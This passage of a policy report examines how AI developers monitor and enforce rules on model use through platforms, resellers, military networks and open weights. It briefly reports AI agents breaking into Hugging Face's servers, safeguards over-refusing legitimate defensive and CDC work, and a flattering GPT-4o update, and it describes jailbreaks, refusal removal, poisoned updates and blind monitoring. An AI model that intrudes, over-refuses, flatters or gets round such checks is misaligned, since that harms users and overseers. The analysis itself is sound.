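The reports count only the violations that developers detect, and outsiders don't know what share that is. If a company reports 1,000 cases, the true total could be 2,000 if it catches half of all violations, or 20,000 if it catches 5%. A rise in detected cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more users. A developer could narrow the range of estimates by having testers submit known violations and publishing the share that its systems caught, though real offenders may be harder to catch than testers.

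The published cases also aren't a fair sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report and warns that they aren't typical. Careless people are also easier to find. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, and Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who commented on the Russian case for WXXI News, thought that the operators' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. Operators who avoided writing their plans into a chatbot would be less likely to appear in any report.

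### What developers know and what they publish

Developers see far more than they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Usage data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change somewhat, because the 2025 index used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But scores also dropped by 2 to 37 points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues judged that OpenAI disclosed enough about how long it keeps data and when it deletes it, and that Anthropic did not.

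*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that developers share usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and policy violations, and publish user feedback. The obstacles it identifies include a lack of common standards, difficulties in sharing data and poor incentives. Without common standards, Anthropic's 11.4 million bans can't be compared with OpenAI's case studies. A company that publishes a large number may also look worse than one that publishes nothing, because there is no agreed definition of a violation.

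Fuller disclosure could also harm users, because the records contain their private conversations. Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that it handed over data in 62 of those 75 cases, affecting 84 accounts. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but a chat may contain someone's medical history or legal troubles. Keeping records for less time protects users' privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence.

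Outside researchers can't examine the logs to check a developer's claims, and their own work may look like misuse. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with fraud has to send it the kind of request that gets accounts banned. Safeguards can also block people who are defending against attacks. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrongly flagged Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with its investigation instead.

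## What is lost when an app maker, cloud platform or reseller stands in between?

Many people who use a foundation model have no account with its developer. They use the model inside another company's product, their employer rents it from a cloud platform, or they buy access from a reseller. An app maker usually sends the developer its users' prompts but not their identities. A cloud platform may send neither, and a reseller may hide that it has customers.

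### One account, thousands of users

An app maker typically opens one API account and receives a key, a secret code that its software attaches to every request. When someone types a question into the app, the software adds the app maker's instructions and sends everything to the developer under that key. The users sign up with the app maker, pay it and accept its terms. The developer receives their requests, but its records attribute them all to one customer, the app maker.

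Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to 50,000 people, and 40 of them use it to write scam emails. Every user sends 20 ordinary requests a month, and the 40 scammers also send 50 prohibited requests each. The model developer receives 1 million ordinary requests and 2,000 prohibited ones that month. A classifier that catches 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones would produce 1,800 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones.

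The developer now knows something is wrong in this app. But all 2,800 flags carry the same key, so it can't tell whether 40 people are responsible or 2,000. It can block the flagged requests, which stops most of the scam emails, but the 40 can reword their requests and try again. If it suspends the account, it stops all 40 but also cuts off 49,960 people who did nothing wrong, or about 1,250 for each violator. The developer also loses a customer and may put the app maker out of business.

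Suspension is therefore more useful as a threat. The app maker would lose only 0.08% of its users by removing the 40, but all of them if the developer closed its account, so it has good reason to act on a complaint. The threat becomes less believable as the app grows, because carrying it out would lose the developer more revenue and harm more innocent people.

### Codes for individual users

A developer can do better if the app maker attaches a code for each user to the requests. Anthropic's *User Profiles*, part of its technical documentation in November 2026, describes such a system. An app maker can register the people it serves and mark each request with the profile of the person who made it. The profile can include a country, an account status and a scrambled version of an email address, which would let Anthropic recognise the same address without reading it.

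In the example, the 1,800 correct flags would fall on 40 codes, about 45 each, while the 1,000 wrong flags would be scattered among 50,000 users. If the wrong flags fell at random, there would be only about a 6% chance that any user at all got three or more. The developer could send the app maker the 40 codes, and the app maker could close those accounts without the other users noticing.

In practice, mistaken flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same users. A security trainer who writes fake scam emails every week would collect flags as quickly as a fraudster, though the app maker may be able to tell them apart, for example because the trainer's employer pays for the account.

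The codes also depend on the app maker's honesty. Anthropic doesn't verify the details, and its instructions make the person's real name optional. An app maker that wanted to protect a violator could give them a new code every day. When the app maker is itself the violator, as with the studio that ran thousands of fictional people on dating apps, there's little reason to believe what it says about its users.

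Anthropic can get around this for some users, because its system also lets an app maker send a user to Anthropic's own verification portal, where Anthropic can approve or reject that person directly. This could work for a small number of people who need special permissions, such as security researchers. The app's other users would stay anonymous to Anthropic.

### Clauses that pass the rules on

The app maker has accepted the developer's acceptable use policy, but its users may have accepted only the app maker's terms. Developers address this with pass-through clauses, which require business customers to impose the same rules on their own users. Stability AI, which makes image models, had such a clause in May 2026. *Downstream Developer Enforcement Obligation*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the text. The clause required businesses that build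 on Stability AI's models to make sure that their users "are prohibited from using our Services in ways that violate this Policy" and to have "appropriate controls" to prevent prohibited uses.

ConductAtlas points out that the policy doesn't define appropriate controls. An app maker could copy the prohibitions into its terms, check nothing and still argue that it had complied. In a longer chain, each firm would have to bind the next one to the prohibitions, and the developer would have to trust them all to check.

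A stricter clause, which ConductAtlas attributes to the AI search company Perplexity, treats any violation by an end user as a violation by the business customer. Under such a clause, the writing assistant's maker would be in breach from the first scam email, however careful it had been. That makes a sanction easier to justify, but the developer still has to find the email. The audit clause that ConductAtlas attributes to Meta would help more with detection, since it requires app makers to keep records and give Meta access to data, systems and staff. But audits take time, and a developer with thousands of business customers could audit only a few of them.

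### What cloud platforms keep to themselves

A developer can see and enforce much less through a cloud platform than through an app maker, because cloud platforms often run the model themselves. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon's cloud business AWS; Microsoft Foundry, part of Azure; and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for the generative AI service on Vertex AI. For example, AWS said in April 2026 that its own team operates the accounts in which Bedrock's models run, and that the models' developers have no access to those accounts.

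The platforms changed their terms during 2026, so the table gives the date of each set of documents.

| Route and date | Who stores prompts and answers | Who looks for abuse | What reaches the developer | Who can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock (October 2026) | AWS, for up to 30 days, if a classifier flags them | AWS, with software | No prompts or answers | Eligible customers, on request |
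| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock (October 2026) | AWS, all of them, for up to 30 days | AWS, with software and sometimes staff | No prompts or answers | Customers that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's models on Azure (May and June 2026) | Microsoft, samples that its systems flag | Microsoft, with software and sometimes staff | No prompts or answers | Customers that Microsoft approves |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry (November 2026) | Anthropic, on Azure or on its own computers | Anthropic | Flagged content, classifier scores, identifiers and usage data | Some customers with zero-retention terms |
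| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's newer models, on Google's platform (November 2026) | Google, all of them, for up to 30 days | Google and the model's developer | Prompts and answers, at least for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Projects that the developer approves |

On Bedrock, a developer can set the conditions for monitoring without seeing the results. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then one of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required data to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the model, including for customers who normally had zero data retention.

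InfoQ (2026) reported that Bedrock customers at first had to accept a setting that let AWS share this data with Anthropic. AWS no longer shares it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, from October 2026, AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. But Anthropic decides which customers may use its models with zero retention. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores nothing for review.

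Anthropic therefore can't compare the prompts of a suspicious Bedrock customer with those of accounts on its own API. This is a serious limit if, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several accounts, and detecting it requires comparing them. If someone divided a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's API, Amazon and Anthropic would each have only part of the evidence.

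In June 2026, AWS still reserved the right to send developers figures from its classifiers, but not the text itself. The October version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* no longer mentions this, so it's unclear whether developers still get them. Even without the text, a developer could have used the figures to spot a sudden rise in flagged requests on Bedrock.

On Azure, Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic monitors the use of Claude. In May 2026 Microsoft stated that prompts sent to OpenAI's models there, and the models' answers, "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft's software looks for patterns of abuse and selects samples, which other software reviews first and staff review if necessary. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude itself, and its safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review, even when the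 model runs on Azure's computers. Anthropic can see about as much of this traffic as it sees on its own API, although the customer pays through Microsoft.

Some customers see that as a drawback. A second InfoQ article (2026) quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and says that a large Dutch bank bars Claude on Foundry because of how Anthropic handles the data. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but the motive is plausible, since many companies choose a cloud platform because they already trust it with their data. A developer that insists on seeing more may lose these customers to a less demanding competitor.

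Google's terms fall between the two. Google Cloud's November 2026 page on abuse monitoring, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, sets stricter rules for other developers' most capable models than for most of Google's own. Google stores all prompts sent to these outside models and all their answers, and both Google and the model's developer run software that searches them for abuse. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic.

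In a July version of its own page, Anthropic tells customers that data stored through Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. That could still be true if Anthropic's software examines the data inside Google's cloud. It's unclear whether Anthropic's staff can read it.

### Exempt customers and the power to cut off access

Large customers can often avoid part of the monitoring. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it doesn't store even those for customers with a negotiated master agreement. Azure customers can apply to have Microsoft store nothing for human review, but in June 2026 Microsoft accepted applications only from customers and partners that its account teams managed or that belonged to an eligible programme. Microsoft's software may still check approved customers' requests as they arrive, but the company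 acknowledged in 2025 that detection may be less accurate without human review.

These exemptions are sensible in that the platform knows who its large customers are, has detailed contracts with them and can sue them. But a large customer may have many users of its own. If the maker of the writing assistant had an exemption, the 40 scammers would benefit from it too. Anthropic also reports cases in which somebody stole or misused a company's login details, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. If that company were exempt, the exemption would also cover whoever was misusing its login details.

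The platform usually decides whether to punish a customer. AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer questions. Google and Microsoft can also suspend customers. On Azure, Microsoft may also decide who gets access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Microsoft offered it through its own Limited Access Program.

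A developer may still be able to withdraw a model from everyone. InfoQ reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. Anthropic could make this request without knowing who was using the models. To ask for a single customer's removal, it would first have to learn that the customer was breaking the rules, and on Bedrock it relies on AWS to find that out.

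### Several rule books on one platform

A platform that looks for violations also has to know which rules apply. In 2024 Klyman compared Anthropic's acceptable use policy with those of the other developers whose models Amazon distributed. Anthropic's policy and each of the others treated fewer than 60% of his 127 categories the same way. Amazon therefore had to apply different rules to different developers' models.

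Much of that disagreement probably came from the length of Anthropic's list of 69 prohibitions. If another developer had only 20 prohibitions, all of which Anthropic shared, the two policies would still differ on 49 of the 127 categories and agree on 78, or 61%. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that the policies contradicted each other, and a customer that followed the longest list would mostly have complied with the shorter ones.

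The differences still matter to a customer that changes models. Only 9 of the 30 policies Klyman reviewed explicitly prohibited political content, and 8 prohibited medical advice. A company that sold software for writing campaign leaflets could have broken the rules by switching to another model on the same platform. Klyman also found that developers' private contracts with platforms often contained use restrictions, but he couldn't establish how far these contracts changed the public policies.

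The platforms haven't merged the separate sets of rules since. In June 2026 AWS said that each developer on Bedrock keeps its own terms and acceptable use policy. ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* adds that AWS's terms bind customers to these policies, which the developers can change independently. A customer's obligations can therefore change without a new agreement with AWS. On Google's platform, Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude.

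Microsoft has gone somewhat further. By July 2025 it had replaced the separate codes of conduct for several of its AI services with a single one. That code covers the models Microsoft sells itself, including OpenAI's, but still does not cover Claude. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software company Optro, lists the terms behind the company's AI features. It gives Microsoft's policy for Azure OpenAI and Anthropic's policy for Claude, even though the terms of service it lists for Claude are on Microsoft's website.

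Anthropic's rules may also be interpreted slightly differently on each platform. AWS's reviewers decide whether a flagged request on Bedrock breaks Anthropic's policy, while Anthropic's staff decide for requests on its own API. If the two teams disagree about where biology research becomes dangerous, a customer could keep its access on one platform and lose it on the other.

### Resellers and hidden customers

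A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on. Many do this openly, because customers want a local supplier or a single contract for several models. Anthropic's system of user profiles has a separate category for resale, in which a profile represents "a company that the platform resells Claude access to". Resellers should give the company's name if they know it, but this is optional here too, so even an authorised reseller's customer may remain anonymous to Anthropic.

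An unauthorised reseller has reasons to hide its customers. They may live in countries where the developer doesn't offer its model, or the developer may already have banned them. To the developer, the reseller's account looks like one customer with unusually varied interests. The developer's sign-up checks apply only to the reseller, and if the developer closes the account, the customers can move to another reseller.

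In two of the biological research cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an intermediary limited what Anthropic could see. The platform that returned within days of its ban had hidden its users and most of their requests. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic could read the messages, but the account identified only the reseller.

Competitors may also hide behind resellers. Developers generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to train rival models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said the companies had used services that resell access to Claude. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic had to link the accounts to see the scale of the copying,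 and banning any one of them would have made almost no difference. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic identified the companies correctly, and it has a commercial interest in accusing them.

A reseller can also buy a model through a cloud platform such as Bedrock. AWS then knows the reseller, and the reseller may know the customer, but the developer normally knows neither, even if no one in the chain lies.

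### When the intermediary can enforce better

An intermediary may understand a request better than the developer. AWS acknowledges that the safety mechanisms on Bedrock can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. Its examples of legitimate use include police analysts reviewing threats and healthcare staff processing notes from crisis interventions. A hospital knows which of its staff are pharmacists, and it can discipline one employee while everyone else keeps working.

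Anthropic has started to design its monitoring around this idea. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 business customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store their prompts and answers in their own cloud account, and Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. If it finds any, it alerts the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Many of the customers had asked for this because strict rules limit who may see some of their data, such as confidential legal material.

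This should work well when the violation harms the customer. A bank wants to know if an employee is planning a cyberattack or a thief is using its account, and it has trained investigators. It works badly when the customer profits from the violation. The dating-app studio would have received an alert about its own deception, and an unauthorised reseller sells concealment as part of its service. An ordinary app maker is in between, since it doesn't want scammers but may not want to spend money looking for them.

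An intermediary also sees only its own users. Suppose five apps each investigate anyone who collects 10 flags, and a scammer collects 8 in each of them. None of the five investigates, although the scammer has 40 flags in total. If all five apps use the same model and send its developer the same scrambled version of the scammer's email address, the developer can add up the flags.

The app maker could therefore judge individual cases, because it knows its users, while the developer gets enough information to check whether the app maker acted. The developer doesn't need users' names for this. When Anthropic runs Claude on Azure's computers, it already stores the prompts and answers there and keeps only data such as classifier scores, identifiers and billing records on its own systems. In the writing assistant example, the developer could send the app maker the 40 codes and check the flags again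 a month later. If the same codes were still being flagged, the developer would have a much stronger case for suspending the whole account.

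## What remains when a closed model runs inside a customer's own system?

A cloud platform may keep a customer's prompts from the model's developer, but the platform still runs the model and usually looks for abuse. Some customers don't want any outsider to do that, so they run a closed model inside a network they control, sometimes an "air-gapped" one with no internet connection. Google, for example, has offered Gemini since 2025 on servers in the customer's own data centre that don't need to contact Google.

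Customers such as armies, intelligence agencies and banks buy this arrangement for secrecy and reliability. The supplier can't read their prompts, and the model keeps working if the internet connection fails or the supplier changes its mind. The supplier can also keep the weights secret by encrypting them and forbidding copying. So even without publishing the weights, a developer can lose nearly all its visibility into how the model is used. The best-documented example is Anthropic's work for the US military, because a dispute in 2026 put many of the details into court records.

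### Claude on military networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using special versions called Claude Gov. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to supplying the model to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department then tested each new version with prompts that imitated real work. Anthropic answered questions but didn't supervise the tests.

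Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with a federal appeals court in Washington, states that the company had no remote kill switch and couldn't see how the department used Claude. Its staff couldn't log in to change or disable a running model, or patch it remotely. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department would test before accepting.

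Claude Gov came with a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score. But the tool couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores, so it couldn't use them to see misuse.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, so it isn't independent. But the government controlled the systems and could have contradicted him. The judge in California found that the government had offered no evidence against his account, and treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

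### Two prohibited uses

Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

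Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of these records into detailed pictures of people's lives. Anthropic could therefore want to prevent a use even if it was lawful. The department answered that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

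On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

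Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, though the military could keep using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and six days later Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

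Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He argued that the company sought an "operational veto" and might disable or alter Claude during military operations. He later supported this with two incidents. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. In a conversation with a military software contractor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in the record showed that the company had tried to stop it.

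The phone call would have given Anthropic a veto only if the department chose to make the call and obey the answer. Anthropic would also have learned from the call about a planned use it couldn't otherwise see. The company denies that it ever asked for an approval role, and says it offered contract wording that ruled one out.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates in his next declaration in the California case. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. A poisoned update is harder to rule out, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the judge noted that many other suppliers of military software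 could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

In the Washington case, the government also pointed to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department gave them access, and that they would then work under the department's supervision.

A developer that could enforce its rules inside a military network would have much the same power the government feared. With a remote shut-off, Anthropic could stop a prohibited use, but it could also interrupt a permitted use by mistake, and a hacker who took over the shut-off could interrupt one deliberately. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even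 if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. That is a good reason for an army to refuse remote control by a supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had such control.

### The courts disagree

On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

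The appeals court in Washington heard arguments about the other designation on 19 May and ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind that designation covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation didn't require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. On that reading, Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk even though it had no access to the model after deployment.

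The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The department feared that a similar refusal during an operation could cost lives. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose experience also came up in California. Staff there were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it's weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation.

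Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that all its judges would probably rehear the case. Both rulings remain in effect for now. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the department can order contractors to stop using Claude in its contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the other designation and related action by other agencies.

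### What Anthropic could still do

Anthropic kept some influence over the department's use of Claude, but most of it came before deployment or at the end of the contract.

| What Anthropic kept | What it could do without seeing any use | Where it needed information |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the contract | Influence a customer that respects its contracts | To discover and prove a breach |
| Behaviour trained into the model | Make the model refuse some requests | To learn which refusals failed or blocked legitimate work |
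| New versions | Withhold an upgrade, or offer one that behaves differently | To find faults, or to respond to a particular breach |
| Refusal to renew | Stop supplying the customer | To use it as a punishment for a breach |

The contract may have affected the department's behaviour even though Anthropic couldn't check whether the department was complying. Government agencies have lawyers and auditors, and many officials would follow a rule because it was in the contract. The department's determination to remove the two prohibitions suggests that it took them seriously, although it also objected to them on principle. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the prohibitions hadn't held back the military's use of Claude, but without access to the prompts, Anthropic could know little more than that nobody had complained.

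A trained refusal works inside a sealed network, but only if the model recognises the prohibited use. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to match two lists of phone locations. The phones might belong to foreign soldiers or to millions of Americans, and the analyst could remove anything that would show which. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether a person or a weapon will act on the answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the department's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce with technology. The Washington court found that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The two statements are consistent because training can block some requests without reliably detecting surveillance or autonomous warfare.

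Anthropic could withhold a better model, but the department could also reject a new version and keep the old one. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone. If a Claude Gov model had the same fault, Anthropic would first have to hear about it from the department, then supply a replacement and wait for approval. Anthropic would still know whom to warn, which a developer often doesn't after publishing a model's weights.

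Refusing to renew was probably Anthropic's strongest power, because it doesn't require any evidence of a breach. It would also end the permitted uses along with the prohibited ones, and a government may be able to resist it. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out, and the Defense Production Act might have let the government compel it to keep supplying Claude. But Amodei had offered to help the department move to another provider and to keep Claude available for as long as that took.

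### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Department of War after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published at the end of February 2026, describes the terms. OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems, and keep employees with security clearances involved. It said this would let it verify for itself that the department respected the prohibitions, partly by running and updating classifiers.

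If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic did. It could change a filter without replacing the model, and a classifier could alert it to suspicious requests. Cloud deployment also keeps the model off the computers inside drones and other weapons, although a weapon could still send requests to the cloud over a network. Staff with security clearances might learn the context of a request, which often isn't clear from its text.

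How much OpenAI can see depends on details its account doesn't give, such as whether its staff can read flagged prompts and how long anyone keeps them. Claude Gov also scored prompts for risk, but the scores didn't reach Anthropic. Having cleared employees doesn't guarantee visibility, because the department decides what they may look at. A classifier that reads a list of phone locations has the same difficulty as a trained refusal.

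The contract may matter as much as the technology, because even a developer that sees every use can't use its contract to punish one that the contract allows. This contract allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the restrictions that OpenAI first published relied heavily on existing law and military policy. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording in March that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

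Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press obtained and the California judge quoted. He was criticising a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion deserves some caution. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting its agreement as safe, and outsiders can't inspect the classified systems to check who is right.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

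Customers can also divide their work between a supplier's cloud and their own computers, so the supplier sees only part of it. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft published the results of a review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the ministry had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Its finding was therefore weak evidence about the ministry's activities as a whole.

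In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft said it hadn't read the ministry's data. Its business records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

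Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian with having sources for information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft needed outside reporting to know where to look, but records of who used which service were then enough to justify a sanction. It could enforce the sanction because the services ran on its own computers. It couldn't have switched off software on the ministry's servers in the same way.

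### Closed models on phones

Developers similarly lose visibility when their models run on consumers' phones. Google's Gemini Nano and Apple's small language model can run entirely on a phone, which keeps prompts private and lets features work without a connection. Google's 2025 documentation for Android app makers said that the system service running Gemini Nano kept no record of prompts or answers after processing them. Someone could use such a model to write a fraudulent message without Google or Apple receiving the text.

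Both companies still have more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because they also control the phone's software and the main app store. In 2025 Apple let other companies build its model into their apps, subject to a list of prohibited uses. Filters on the phone check prompts and answers without sending them to Apple. Apple can also review an app before accepting it and remove it later if journalists or users report a problem. Apple can therefore act against a harmful app without reading anyone's prompts, but reviewing and removing apps does little to stop a person from misusing a harmless one.

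Apple and Google can also replace the model through a software update. They don't need to know how anyone used the old model to do this, but the update doesn't reach phones that their owners keep offline.

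## What changes when the weights are published?

Anthropic couldn't read the US military's prompts, but it knew who its customer was, had a contract with it and could decline to supply the next version of Claude. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually gives up these advantages as well. Anyone can download the model, share copies and keep using it indefinitely.

### The controls that disappear

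The developer first loses the ability to require an account. It may ask people to fill in a form with their name and email address before a download, but someone who gets the same files from another website or a colleague never sees that form. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use models without their original safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a free program that can download a model and run it on the user's own computer, while only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. Someone who follows the Ollama instructions may never visit the model developer's page.

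The developer also can't log requests when people run the model on their own computers. Anthropic's investigation of biological research began with a blocked prompt and continued through the records of related accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has neither kind of evidence about private use, so it depends on outsiders to report problems. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to ignore its restrictions and produce instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. CBS News reports that Mindgard alerted Moonshot but hadn't heard back. If a criminal had done the same on their own computer, Moonshot would probably never have found out.

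Filters become optional once the weights are published. A developer can release filters with the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the model can easily switch them off. A careful company will install its own. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn businesses that they may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A hospital could therefore have filters that suit its work better than the developer's, though a fraudster can run the same model with none.

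Tse and colleagues make a similar point about watermarks, which identify text and images as AI-made. The provider of a closed model can add a watermark to everything its service produces, but someone running their own copy of an open model can leave it out. The developer then loses one of the few ways it might have recognised its model's output after it reached the public.

People who hold the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, or weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that harmless fine-tuning can erode the safeguards of open models, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Microsoft and NVIDIA add that merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks.

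Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its letters to patients. The staff will probably check whether the model writes better letters, but they may not check whether it now answers dangerous questions it used to refuse, and they couldn't tell from the letters. If the clinic had fine-tuned a closed model through an API, the developer could have tested the result before anyone used it.

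### No forced updates and no recall

When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, users got the earlier version back without doing anything. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI would have to persuade everyone with a copy to replace it, and it doesn't know who they all are. Their number can't be worked out from the 3 million monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues cite, because one company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and a single download may supply thousands of users.

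The nearest evidence on how many of them would switch if OpenAI asked is about upgrades to Ollama, the program that runs the models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable computers running Ollama. For each of five security flaws that newer versions had already fixed, they tracked the internet addresses that still had an older version. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% of those addresses had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, depending on the flaw, and most of the others still ran the old version. Hundreds of new addresses also appeared with versions that predated the fix.

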